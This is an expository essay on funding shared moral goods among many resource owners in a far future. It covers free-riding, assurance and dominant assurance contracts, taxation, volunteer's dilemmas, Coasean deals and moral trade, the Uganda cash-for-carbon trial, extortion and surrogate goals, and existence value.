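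Warm glow explains why many people give something, but it doesn't mean they give enough. The 57% were paying for a feeling, since their money did nothing for the charity. Forethought counts this warm glow as a private good because only the giver enjoys it. A group could similarly make a modest gift towards ending suffering, feel good about it and stop. The third experiment is more encouraging because it suggests that people also care about the result and may get some satisfaction from paying taxes for it.

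Wei Dai made a related objection to Christiano's account of poverty relief. If people regarded poverty relief as a public good, governments would presumably try as hard to coordinate on foreign aid as they do on pollution or arms control. He suspects that donors mostly want to see themselves, or have others see them, as good people. Christiano replied that international coordination is weak in general, so weak coordination on aid is little evidence of what people want. This disagreement matters for universal values because a tax or contract can only help people act on a concern they already have.

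### Ten billion people and a hundred trillion dollars

Forethought applies Christiano's reasoning to a future in which people own far more than they need. In its example, each of a million galaxy owners values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilisations. If they all switch to creating happy civilisations, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off.

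A more detailed model has three kinds of spending. *Basics* are things like food, shelter and personal luxuries. *Self-sims* stand for anything only their owner values, such as simulations of that person. *Consensium* is Forethought's name for whatever best satisfies the values that everyone shares. Person i has the utility function

uᵢ = √xᵢ + 0.025yᵢ + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where xᵢ is the person's spending on basics, yᵢ is their spending on self-sims, and g is everyone's combined spending on consensium. Total wealth is $100 trillion, there are 10 billion people, and a unit of anything costs $1.

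If a single ruler owns everything, each dollar of self-sims adds 0.025 to the ruler's utility and each dollar of consensium adds only 0.000000000005, so the ruler buys no consensium. Once the ruler has spent x dollars on basics, another dollar of basics adds 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 when x is 400. The ruler therefore spends $400 on basics and everything else on self-sims.

If 10 billion people have $10,000 each and act separately, the same calculation applies to each, so each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims.

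If people can bind one another to act together, each dollar a person gives to consensium comes with a dollar from everybody else. Ten billion dollars of consensium add 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹² = 0.05 to each person's utility, twice as much as a dollar of self-sims, so nobody buys self-sims. People buy basics only until the utility of another dollar of them, 1/(2√x), falls to 0.05. This happens at x = 100, so each person spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium.

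| | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, uncoordinated | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, coordinated | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination nearly doubles each person's utility, from 260 to 505. But a person does better still if everyone else pays and they don't.

| | This person pays | This person doesn't pay |
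|---|---|---|
| Everyone else pays | 505 | 755 |
| Nobody else pays | 10 | 260 |

Whatever the others do, refusing to pay adds 250. If all 10 billion people reason this way, they end up with 260 each.

The result also depends on a sharp threshold in the number of people coordinating. People in the model value a dollar of self-sims 5 billion times as much as a dollar of consensium, so coordination achieves nothing with fewer than 5 billion people. Forethought considers ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and a few billion somewhat plausible. Above the threshold, even quite selfish people put nearly all their money into the shared good, so how much people care matters much less than what they care about.

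This helps universal values only if people agree to fund them. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a dollar spent on their nation at 0.01 and a dollar of consensium at 0.0001. Coordinating with a billion fellow nationalists gets them 10 million units of value for each dollar they pay, while coordinating with all 10 billion people gets them only 1 million. The nationalist therefore prefers the smaller group, even though everyone shares the broader value. People might also jointly fund things that others consider worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

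### When one ruler would fund more

Forethought's conclusion that power should be widespread and people should coordinate depends on how people respond to prices, because coordination makes consensium much cheaper for each person. If people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared aims, as they seem to do with charity today, a lower price doesn't change how much they spend. If that fraction is 5%, $5 trillion goes to consensium whether the wealth belongs to one ruler, 10 billion separate owners or 10 billion coordinated ones.

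With diminishing returns, the number of owners matters even when they don't coordinate. For example, each person's utility might be √x + 0.1√g, where x is what they spend on their private wants and g is everyone's total spending on a shared aim. The conditions in Forethought's appendix then give these results for a thousand people.

| Who decides | Part of all resources that goes to the shared aim |
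|---|---|
| A thousand people, uncoordinated | 0.001% |
| One ruler | 1% |
| A thousand people, coordinated | 91% |

The ruler's private wants become less urgent long before the money runs out, while each of the thousand people has a thousandth as much and still wants more for themselves. Dividing power without a way to coordinate is therefore worse for the shared aim.

For some preferences, one ruler can contribute more to a shared aim than even a group of people who coordinate. Suppose each person values their first unit for private use at 1, any further private units at 0, and each unit spent on the shared aim at 0.0005. A ruler with 10,000 units keeps one and spends 9,999 on the shared aim. If a thousand people split the 10,000 units and agree to give equally, each unit a person gives is matched by everyone else and brings that person 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5. This is less than the value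 of their first private unit, so each person keeps one unit and the group spends only 9,000 on the shared aim.

This exception seems less important for a very rich future. With 10 billion units instead of 10,000, the thousand people would still keep only 1,000 for themselves, so the outcome would barely differ from the ruler's. The exception would matter if private wants took up much of the total. The fixed-fraction case is more worrying, because more wealth doesn't weaken it.

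### Norms and contracts

People might contribute without a government if others would think badly of them for not contributing. Faias and colleagues describe a rule of reciprocity, proposed by the economist Robert Sugden, under which people must match what others give as long as the others give what they should. This leads to an efficient result if everyone agrees on how much each should give, but otherwise people still give too little. *Distributed public goods provision* (Christiano 2020) proposes a norm that aims to be efficient and to prevent newcomers who ignore it from leaving the original community worse off. The proposal assumes that utility is linear in money, and people with other preferences might be able to manipulate it.

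Forethought doubts that norms can support anything very large. Social pressure probably works best in communities of hundreds or thousands, may promote arbitrary goals, and is hard to renegotiate when it demands too much or punishes too harshly. Faias and colleagues mention a more hopeful theoretical result, in which coordinated punishment of people who don't contribute can work better in larger groups. But this requires detecting who isn't contributing, which may be difficult across galaxies.

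An *assurance contract* takes effect only if enough people sign it. If it requires everyone's signature, signing is safe because no one contributes unless everyone does, and nobody can free-ride because a single refusal cancels the contract. This also makes the contract extremely fragile. One refusal can block a good that depends on the sum of contributions, as if it were a weakest-link good, which depends on the smallest contribution.

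A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign can still take effect if some refuse, but this gives each person a reason to refuse. Forethought models a thousand people who each value a dollar of consensium at one cent. If at least 900 sign, each signer pays $1. With exactly 900 signers, consensium gets $900, which is worth $9 to each person, so a signer gains $8 and a non-signer gains $9. Someone who expects all the others to sign therefore does better by refusing.

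Signing helps a person only when exactly 899 others sign, because their own signature then makes the difference. Let X be the number of other signers. In equilibrium, when people are indifferent between signing and not signing,

8 × Pr(X = 899) = Pr(X ≥ 900).

The left side is the gain from being the decisive signer, and the right side is the expected waste from spending a dollar on a contract that would have succeeded anyway. If everyone signs with the same probability, the two sides are equal when that probability is about 89.5%, and the contract then succeeds about a third of the time. If people became more likely to sign, each would feel less needed, and some would stop signing.

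A larger population raises the potential gains but makes any one signature less likely to be decisive. If 100 million people value consensium 0.1% as much as self-sims, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it 0.001% as much, the contract almost never succeeds, although each person would pay $1 for something worth $900 to them. Forethought puts the chance of success in this second case at 0.001%, but its equation gives about 0.1%. By the same equation, a contract among a thousand people needs a gain of about $12 per dollar paid to have an even chance of success, while one among 100 million needs about $3,800.

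*Dominant assurance contracts* add a small payment to signers if the contract fails. When the contract needs everyone to sign, this makes signing strictly better than refusing, but one irrational or misjudged person can still make it fail. When it needs 90% of a thousand people, a ten-cent payment raises the chance of success from about a third to a little over 40%. Forethought says the effect is modest because people refuse mainly in the hope of getting the good without paying. The payment doesn't reduce this hope, since signers receive it only when nobody gets the good.

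*Quadratic funding* encourages small gifts by matching them. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so if 100 people give $1 each, it gets $10,000. The donors gave $100 of this, and a matching fund has to supply the other $9,900. Without a government that taxes people, it isn't clear who would pay into the fund.

### Staying out of a fair scheme

These contracts might just be badly designed. Economists have invented many cleverer schemes that lead participants to fund the efficient amount of a public good. Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good*, point out that the designers of these schemes had assumed everyone would take part. Their model adds an earlier stage in which each agent decides whether to join, knowing that those who stay out will enjoy the good too.

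Suppose each group has 60 units and values outcomes by the x × G formula, and a fair scheme has every member give 30. With three members, the total is 90 and each group values the outcome at 30 × 90 = 2,700. If one group stays out, the total falls to 60, but that group keeps all 60 of its units and values the outcome at 60 × 60 = 3,600.

A group gains by leaving whenever there are more than two members. With a hundred groups, two would join and 98 would stay out, without any group breaking a promise or hiding what it wants. The shared aim would then get 60 units instead of the efficient 3,000.

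In *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (2010), Saijo and Yamato extended the result to more general conditions and found that the incentive to join weakens as the number of agents grows. The theorem covers only some classes of schemes that run once. As Forethought summarises it, no voluntary scheme of these kinds can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good they can't be shut out of. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, where people can see who contributed before, but thinks one of these might work.

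Free-riding also depends on the kind of good being funded. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) contrast goods that people can have in any amount with threshold goods, which have equilibria in which people fund them efficiently. A single inspection system with a fixed price might therefore be easier to fund than an open-ended programme to create as much happiness as possible, because each contributor can see that the system won't exist without them. But people may not reach such an equilibrium. In *Contributing or Free-Riding?*, Furusawa and Konishi (2010) let the contributing group form freely and find that a stable group always exists but usually provides less than the efficient amount.

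### Deleting a value to escape the bill

Advanced technology could remove some of these obstacles. If a designer could read everyone's preferences and everyone were perfectly rational, the designer could write a contract that required the signature of everyone who cared, and they would all sign. Forethought argues that the same technology would create another way to free-ride.

1. Somebody expects that a designer will soon offer a contract to everyone who cares about ending suffering.
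2. Before the offer, they change their own mind so that they no longer care.
3. The designer sees that they would refuse and leaves them out of the contract.
4. The others fund the project. By the person's original values, this is the best possible result, since suffering ends and they pay nothing.

In the model with 10 billion people, this is the difference between 755 and 505. But everyone has the same incentive to delete the value, and if they all do, nobody is left to sign.

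The designer could promise in advance to offer the contract to everyone who had ever held the value, and to cancel it if any of them refused. Deleting the value would then defeat its own purpose. But people could try to delete it before the designer made this promise, so the two sides would race to commit first. The designer would also need a reliable record of everyone's past values.

Deleting a value would have other drawbacks. A group that no longer cared about suffering would have no reason to prevent it in its own regions, or to object if the others later abandoned the project. Before deleting the value, it would have to be very confident that the others would keep contributing. Groups may also refuse to tamper with their deepest values just to contribute less. The danger of free-riding this way is more serious when a group can restore the value later, or can delete only its willingness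 to contribute and keep everything else.

### A government that can tax

Forethought was initially optimistic about voluntary contracts, but now thinks it is best to keep a government, or a fairly small number of governments, with the power to tax. People would vote on which shared goods to fund, and the government would make everyone pay, but it would not have to run everything. It could also deal with dangers that threaten whole galaxies. Forethought wants power to be widespread enough that many people gain from pooling their money, but not so fragmented that millions of independent states cannot make one another contribute.

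A government taxes people whether or not they share the value. Christiano would exempt purely selfish people, but asking who wants to pay less tax wouldn't identify them. Forethought acknowledges that in a democracy a minority may pay for things it has no interest in while the goods it most wants get no funding. If people suffer more from threats than they gain from shared projects, a larger common budget may be bad for them, since it gives others something to threaten.

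Baltzly (2020), in *Concerning Publicized Goods*, objects to the general argument that we need a state because only a state can provide public goods. He thinks many of these goods are public only because a government decided to make them free to all, so the argument can justify far too much. The objection has some force here. A meal for a hungry person is a private good, and it is a moral public good because other people want the person to have it. By that standard, anything enough people have moral feelings about could qualify for tax funding, including the punishment of people whose way of life they dislike. To show that everyone would gain from a tax, we need evidence that the taxpayers value what it buys.

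A government powerful enough to tax every group would also be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. If each government covered only some of the groups that share the value, governments would free-ride on one another. Christiano suggests that countries whose citizens cared equally about themselves, their country and the world might each spend 10% of their redistribution abroad, though all would prefer an agreement to spend 50%. Civilisations too far apart to tax one another would need something else, such as the cooperation without contact that Forethought also discusses.

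### Waiting for someone else to intervene

The cases so far involve people free-riding on one another's spending. Universal values can also lead to free-riding when several groups want an outsider to stop doing something. Suppose ten groups want there to be no suffering anywhere, and an eleventh is causing some. Any one of the ten could spend 4 units to end it, by force or otherwise, and ending it is worth 10 units to each of them.

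A group that acts gets 10 − 4 = 6, which is better than letting the suffering continue. But a group that waits gets 10 if another group acts. Game theorists call this a *volunteer's dilemma*. If the groups can't agree on who should go first and all act with the same probability, then in equilibrium acting and waiting are equally good for each group, which happens when there is a 40% chance that none of the others will act.

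| Groups that want to stop it | Chance that a given group acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |
| 100 | 1% | 40% |

The suffering is more likely to continue when a hundred groups oppose it than when one does. If ending it took 40 units instead of 4, no group would act alone, although ten groups could contribute 4 each for something worth 10 to each of them.

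Groups may find it easier to start acting when they are unequal. If one is much richer or cares much more, the groups can be fairly sure that it will act and the others won't. That group would then pay for everyone. Faias and colleagues note that the model predicts only the richest will give when there are many contributors. They also mention that economists have used the model to study what countries contribute to military alliances.

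A group that waits isn't always free-riding. Jeffrey Paul discusses an argument that wealthy egalitarians aren't hypocrites for keeping their money if their goal is equality everywhere, since giving it all away wouldn't achieve that goal. A group with a strict all-or-nothing value has the same excuse if it can stop only one of three outsiders who are causing suffering, but a group with an additive value doesn't.

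Strategy-stealing can make this problem worse. The group that intervenes spends resources while the other nine keep theirs, so it falls behind. If the groups copy whichever is best at preserving its share, they will copy one that waited.

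## Paying others to refrain

Instead of using force to end suffering in someone else's territory, a group could pay the owners to stop it. The owners would keep their territory, and the group would get the only thing it wanted control of the territory for. The people who share a universal value still have to decide who among them pays, but suppose they have done so and act as a single buyer.

### Cattle and crops

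The economist Ronald Coase made the classic case for such deals in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He considers a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. Suppose one more steer would earn the cattle-raiser $100 and destroy crops worth $150. If the cattle-raiser has a right to let the herd roam, the farmer can offer $125 not to keep the extra steer, and each of them gains $25. If the farmer has a right to undamaged crops, the cattle-raiser would have to pay at least $150 for permission, which is more than the steer would earn. In both cases the cattle-raiser doesn't keep the extra steer, and the law only determines whether the farmer has to pay.

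Economists later turned this reasoning into the Coase theorem. As Harstad (2012) states it in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, if property rights are well defined and bargaining costs nothing, the outcome is efficient and is the same whoever held the rights at the start. Critics reply that real environmental disputes seldom meet either condition. For example, no world government defines each country's right to pollute, and countries often do better by staying away from the negotiations.

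With universal values, who starts with the rights can matter a great deal. Suppose a group owns 10 units of resources and would give up all of them to prevent torture in someone else's region. If the region's owner has a right to torture and values it at 20 units, the group can't afford to buy the owner out. If the group instead has a right to forbid torture, the owner would have to buy permission, and the group might not sell at any price, because its wealth limits what it can pay but not what it would accept. The part of the Coase theorem that says the outcome doesn't depend on who starts with the rights therefore fails here, and dividing the universe into regions whose owners may do as they like determines who has to pay.

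### Trading on moral differences

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) applies the idea of trade to moral disagreement. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animals and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have made the change alone, and both think the deal makes the world better. Victoria could also pay strangers to become vegetarians.

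People can trade even when they are direct opponents. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. They could agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. If each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other side, each expects the opposing gift to cancel half of their own. To each of them, the two gifts together are then worth the same as $500 for their own side. Both should therefore prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

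Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, of which there are two kinds. *Factual trust* is confidence that the other person is keeping the bargain. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, but they can check on each other and end the deal if one of them cheats, or each can put down a deposit that they lose if they break it. *Counterfactual trust* is confidence that the other person wouldn't have done the same thing for nothing. Paul might have become a vegetarian next year anyway, and even he may not know whether he would have. Contract law can't help with this, and the problem gets worse the longer the deal lasts.

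A buyer with a universal value therefore needs clear entitlements, a known baseline, performance it can check and promises it can enforce. Its own promises may also be hard to trust. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal once they have received what they were promised, if nobody can enforce it and their reputation won't suffer. Someone who thinks breaking promises is wrong in itself is therefore a better trading partner.

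### A group with 10% of everything

Suppose a group holds 10% of all resources and wants a practice to end everywhere. Stopping would cost the other owners 2% of their holdings, or 1.8% of the total. The group could compensate them fully and have 8.2% left. In general, if stopping costs others a fraction k of their holdings, a group can compensate them fully when its share of all resources is at least k/(1 + k). The group needs just under 2% of all resources if stopping costs others 2% of their holdings, and a third if it costs them half.

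However, owners may charge more than their costs. Let one unit be 1% of all resources. Suppose the group has 10 units and values ending the practice everywhere at 10 units, while a single owner holds the other 90. If stopping costs the owner 1.8 units, the gain from a deal is 10 − 1.8 = 8.2. If they divide that gain equally, the group pays 1.8 + 4.1 = 5.9 units and comes out 4.1 ahead.

If the other side is instead split into 90 owners with one unit each, stopping costs each of them 0.02. If the group's value is additive, a single clean region is worth a ninetieth of 10, or about 0.11. The group and each owner settle on a price of about 0.066, and the total is again 5.9. If an owner demands more than 0.11, the group can refuse and lose only a ninetieth of the benefit.

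If the group has an all-or-nothing value, 89 clean regions are worth nothing to it. Once the other 89 owners have agreed to accept compensation for only their costs, the last can demand the entire surplus of 8.2. But every owner can claim to be the last. The deal can collapse even if no owner demands nearly that much. If each asks for 0.12, six times its cost, the total is 10.8, which is more than the group owns.

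The outcome also depends on how the group pays. It could offer a single contract that takes effect only if everybody signs. If all 91 parties then divide the surplus equally, each gains 0.09, and the group spends nearly everything it has. Or it could pay the owners one at a time, with no refunds if a later owner refuses. The last owner would then take half of the remaining gain, leaving the group 4.99 ahead from that point on. The second-last owner, foreseeing this, would take about half of the 4.99, and each earlier owner would reason the same way. When eight owners remain, the group can expect to gain only 0.019 by continuing, which is less than the 0.02 that a ninth owner would need. With nine or more owners, the group would therefore never make the first payment.

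| Who sells, and how | Additive value: group's gain | All-or-nothing value: group's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 90 owners, paid one at a time | 4.1 | No deal |
| 90 owners, one contract that everyone must sign | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The group would do much better if it could make a final offer slightly above cost and convince every owner that a single refusal would cancel the deal, since each would then prefer a small profit to none. But, like an assurance contract that needs every signature, this deal would still fail if one owner refused by mistake or out of spite. It would also help if the 90 owners had a common government that could sell on their behalf.

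Forethought describes a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. Some are in museums and some owners won't sell for sentimental reasons, but the collector may still get most of the coins despite owning only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth. This is encouraging if the collector wants as many coins as possible, but the money would be wasted if they only care about having a complete set.

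### Paying forest owners in Uganda

*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial of paying people to refrain from clearing forest. A local charity in western Uganda offered forest owners 70,000 shillings ($28) a year for each hectare they left intact. The researchers chose 60 of 121 villages by lottery to get the offer, which lasted two years. Owners had to enrol all their primary forest, so they couldn't protect one patch and clear another, and monitors made spot checks. Satellite images taken about a year and a half after the programme began showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2% in the villages offered payments and 9.1% in the others.

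Only 32% of the eligible owners enrolled, and 88% of those kept their forest. Most of the owners who stayed out didn't know about the programme or didn't understand it. Some suspected a plot to take their land, and some preferred to cut their trees. Jayachandran and colleagues found that enrolment was unrelated to how much clearing they predicted for each owner. Ord's problem of counterfactual trust could otherwise have undermined the result, since they calculate that the payments would have saved no forest if the owners least inclined to clear their land had been the ones to enrol.

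For an additive value, halving the loss of trees at this price is a clear success. The programme cost $0.46 for each tonne of carbon dioxide it delayed, and the researchers put the benefit at 2.4 times the cost. But they had to assume what owners did once the payments stopped. The 2.4 is for owners who cleared their land 50% faster than usual until they had caught up. The ratio falls to 0.8 if they caught up at once, and rises to 14.8 if they went back to their normal pace. Someone who wants a practice to end for good has to keep paying, or pay once for a promise that binds the owner and any later owners.

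The payments also affected people outside the deal. Enrolled owners patrolled their land more and let fewer people gather firewood there, which probably hurt poorer neighbours. Ord acknowledges that moral trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, though he expects it to benefit outsiders more often.

### When the practice moves elsewhere

Paying one owner to stop clearing trees may lead another to start, which economists call *leakage*. Jayachandran and colleagues measured tree cover across whole villages, so their figures include any clearing that shifted between owners in the same village. They found no sign that clearing had moved to nearby villages where owners weren't paid. They couldn't check whether it had moved outside the study region, and they think a larger programme would probably have affected the national timber market.

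Leakage is a well-known problem in climate policy. If a coalition of countries burns less fuel, the world price falls and other countries burn more. If it extracts less, the price rises and others extract more. In most estimates that Harstad cites, the increase elsewhere is 5–25% of the coalition's cut. One long-run estimate is 130%, which would mean the policy raised total emissions.

Harstad proposes that the coalition buy foreign deposits and leave them in the ground. Suppose oil sells for $50 a barrel, and a country outside the coalition uses only its deposits that cost less than this to extract. If the coalition cut its own production and the price rose to $60, that country would open the deposits that cost between $50 and $60. The coalition can prevent this by first buying the deposits that cost between, say, $45 and $60, which should be fairly cheap because they would earn their owner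 little profit. In Harstad's model, once countries have made every such deal that benefits both sides, the outcome is efficient, even though they bargained only in pairs and never agreed on emissions.

In 1987, two American organisations bought $650,000 of Bolivia's foreign debt for $100,000, and in exchange Bolivia agreed to protect nearly four million acres of forest and grassland.

Harstad's solution works because deposits stay where they are and nobody can make new ones. But if a group pays some owners to stop using suffering minds as cheap labour, that labour becomes scarcer and more profitable, and any other owner may be able to start using it. Buying up the source would work only if the practice needed something rare, such as a particular material or a secret design.

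### Why the buyer waits

The Coase theorem suggests that rich countries should be buying tropical forests on a large scale if they value them more than loggers do. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) explains why they might not. Someone who buys a car wants to use it, but someone who wants to conserve a forest already has what they want for as long as the owner leaves it standing, so they may as well wait. The owner will cut the trees after concluding that no one will ever pay, but an owner who is sure that someone will pay soon will leave the forest standing, and the buyer again has no reason to pay.

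Since neither side can settle on a predictable course, the equilibrium is for each to act with some probability in every period. Let C be what the owner gains by cutting, E what the buyer loses if the forest goes, P the price, and δ the value today of one unit received next period. Leaving aside any cost of protecting the forest after the sale, the chance b that the buyer buys and the chance c that the owner then cuts are

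b = C/(P − C) × (1 − δ)/δ

c = (1 − δ)P/(E − δP).

Suppose the forest is worth five times as much to the buyer as to the owner (C = 1 and E = 5), and they would split the difference at P = 3. With δ = 0.9, the buyer buys with a 5.6% chance in each period and, if he doesn't, the owner cuts with a 13% chance. The buyer has only about a 31% chance of ending up with the forest.

Owners have bad incentives in this model. An owner gains by making the forest more profitable to cut, for instance by building logging roads, because the buyer then has to act sooner. Making the forest more valuable to conserve doesn't help the owner, because the buyer becomes less likely to buy. Harstad also gives the example of villagers in the Solomon Islands who had agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from a conservation group. After receiving little of the money, they killed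 as many as 900 dolphins.

The model assumes that a buyer can avoid negotiating, which Harstad calls a strong and crucial assumption. If the two sides had to meet, they would agree immediately. The model also describes a harm that hasn't happened yet. A group that wants to end suffering already in progress loses something every day it waits, so it has a much better reason to pay promptly than a group that wants to preserve an untouched wilderness.

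### Starting a practice in order to stop

An owner who builds a logging road may want the timber, but Ord notes that moral trade can also reward people for taking up practices they have no interest in. For example, someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay them to stop.

Suppose only 30 of the 90 owners in the earlier example engage in the practice, and the group, whose value is additive, pays each of them 0.066 to stop. This costs about 2 units. If the other 60 owners see this and take up the practice too, the cost rises to 5.9, and the extra money only reverses the increase that the offer caused. If the money runs out before all 90 are paid, there may be more suffering than before the offer.

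Ord isn't very worried, because people would stop making such offers if they believed the offers made things worse. This seems right for a single careful buyer. But if several buyers act independently, each may gain from its own purchases while together they make the practice more profitable to take up. An owner who has already built facilities for it may also keep using them after the offers end.

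The obvious remedy is to pay only for improvements on a baseline, but this gives the recipient a reason to manipulate the baseline. Norway's agreement with Guyana pays $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide and assumes 100 tonnes per hectare, so each hectare of avoided deforestation earns Guyana $500. Avoided deforestation is the baseline minus actual deforestation, and Harstad notes that the parties set the baseline partly by negotiation. Raising it by 1,000 hectares would earn Guyana another $500,000 even if actual deforestation stayed the same.

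A group could instead refuse to pay anyone who took up the practice after a certain date. This removes the incentive to start for money, but it also prevents the group from buying out any later owners who want the practice for its own sake.

### Trade and extortion

Taking up a practice in order to be paid to stop is close to making a threat. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over resources, which she would use for things he doesn't value. Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been there. Trade, by contrast, leaves both sides better off than they would have been without each other. Paying Alice not to mistreat animals can therefore be trade or extortion, depending on whether she would have mistreated them if nobody had been willing to pay.

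If bad things weigh much more than good ones, using even a small fraction of resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the future's value. Even if no threats are carried out, scrupulous groups may lose most of their resources to unscrupulous ones. A law against threats might solve the problem, but Forethought isn't sure that all sides would accept such a law or that it would last. Forethought also says that it hasn't looked deeply into the subject, and that little has been published about it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

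Pooling money for a shared value may make this worse, because a coordinated group gives anyone making threats a single target that all its members care about. Forethought doubts that such groups would end up worse off overall by their own standards, except perhaps groups that mainly want to prevent bad things, as many people with universal values do.

### Refusing to pay, and surrogate goals

The simplest defence is never to give in to extortion. Threateners gain nothing from threatening a group if they are certain it won't pay, but they have to be very certain. Suppose a threatener demands 1 unit and would lose 0.1 by carrying out the threat. If it always follows through when the group refuses, making the threat is profitable whenever the chance of payment is above about 9%. The group also has to tell extortion from honest offers, which again requires knowing what the other side would have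 done anyway. Some threateners may misjudge the group's resolve or want a reputation for carrying out threats. A group with an additive value can accept that a threat is occasionally carried out if refusing to pay deters many others, but a group with an all-or-nothing value can't.

*Surrogate goals* would make executed threats harmless. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann first published it in 2017. As Baumann explains in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an agent adopts an additional, meaningless goal in the hope that threats will target it instead of the agent's other goals. For example, a group that hates torture might also commit itself to hating platinum spheres of one exact diameter, and respond to threats to make them exactly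 as it would have responded to threats of torture. If it refused to give in and the threatener followed through, the result would be platinum spheres instead of torture.

A surrogate goal doesn't save the group any money, since the group gives in as often as before. It is also hard to design. The threatener must do at least as well by threatening the surrogate goal, or it will keep threatening the original one. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) explains that this is difficult to ensure when only the threatener knows how much carrying out each kind of threat would harm it. Carrying out a threat of torture might ruin its reputation or provoke other groups, and the target can't tell how much that matters to the threatener. The group could make the surrogate more tempting by conceding more when someone threatens it, but that makes threats more profitable and invites more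 of them. The threatener also has to believe that the group will treat the spheres like torture, although everyone knows why the group adopted the goal.

### Who cannot be bought

Surrogate goals are also useless against someone who wants the suffering itself. Ord shows that people with completely opposed views on one issue can still trade if they aren't opposed on something else. A sadist who also wants a long life or a great art collection may therefore accept payment to refrain. But a sadist who wants only as much suffering as possible would accept resources for ending the suffering in one region only if those resources could be used to produce more suffering elsewhere. If the deal forbids this, the payment is worthless to them.

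Other owners may refuse for reasons of conscience. Ord notes that people who think certain acts are forbidden can't make trades that require those acts. Someone who considers a cruel ritual a sacred duty could regard a generous offer as a stronger temptation. An owner whose satiable wants are already met may also be impossible to pay in resources. Such an owner should be willing to give up 2% of their holdings for almost nothing if the practice is merely convenient, but if it is one of the few things they want, the group has nothing to offer. Owners who only want to grow are easier to pay, though they will use the payment to grow further.

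If 89 of the 90 owners would accept payment to refrain and the last never will, a group with an additive value pays those 89, but a group with a strict all-or-nothing value has no reason to pay any of them, so the practice continues in all 90 regions. Even if all 90 agree, the group can't make a deal with owners who don't exist yet.

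## Valuing parts of the universe that nobody uses

People can pay an owner to leave something alone, but most of the universe has no owner. Some people want distant planets or galaxies to stay unowned and unchanged, although neither they nor anyone they know will ever go there. Economists have argued since the 1960s about how to treat wishes like these, mostly in disputes over rivers, forests and oil spills.

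### Value without use

*Existence value* is the value someone places on a thing's existence, apart from any use of it. The idea comes from John Krutilla's article "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967). *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) describes the dispute behind it. Gifford Pinchot, an early head of the US Forest Service, wanted to manage nature for human use, while John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, wanted to protect it for its own sake. When San Francisco asked to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite, Pinchot conceded that the wild valley was beautiful but gave people's feelings about it no weight in the decision.

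Krutilla argued that if the loss of a species or a landscape causes people "acute distress and a sense of genuine relative impoverishment", then its survival is part of their real income, and anyone planning a dam should count the loss as a cost. This existence value would disappear if people stopped caring about the species or landscape. Muir, however, thought rattlesnakes were "good for themselves", which means they have *intrinsic value*, which a thing has whether or not anybody cares about it.

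People can also value a place they don't use because they may want to use it later, or because they want to leave it to posterity. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Quantification* lists both alongside existence value. Someone with only these reasons needn't object if their descendants eventually mine the place.

Krutilla gave two arguments for leaning towards preservation. First, people can still dam a wild canyon later, but they can't restore one they have already flooded. Second, technology keeps providing substitutes for timber and ore but not for canyons, so over time development becomes less valuable and preservation more valuable. He and his colleagues applied this to Hells Canyon on the Snake River, where several parties wanted to build another dam. They concluded that if both trends continue, any worthwhile development should happen immediately, and none should follow.

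### Asking people what they would pay

Economists use surveys to measure non-use values, such as the value people place on a wilderness they never visit, because ticket sales don't capture them. This method is called *contingent valuation*. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* reviews the method and its critics. Researchers typically describe a place, a threat to it and a way to pay for preventing the harm, such as a tax, and then ask people how much they would pay.

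The best-known case followed the *Exxon Valdez* disaster of 1989, when a tanker spilled oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. A state-funded survey, later published by Carson and colleagues (2003), estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. A separate estimate put the direct loss from missed recreation in the Sound at about $4 million. If both figures are right, nearly all the harm fell on people who lost no fishing or boating trips. Resources' *Assessing Damages from the Valdez Oil Spill* says economists generally treat such losses as being as real as lost uses. But the oil industry stood to gain a lot by showing that such surveys were unreliable.

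Critics had good reason to doubt the answers, since no one can check them against what people actually buy. William Desvousges and colleagues illustrated the problem by asking shoppers at two malls what they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in open ponds of waste oil. Some read that the plan would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, which works out to four cents a bird in the first group and about a twentieth of a cent in the last.

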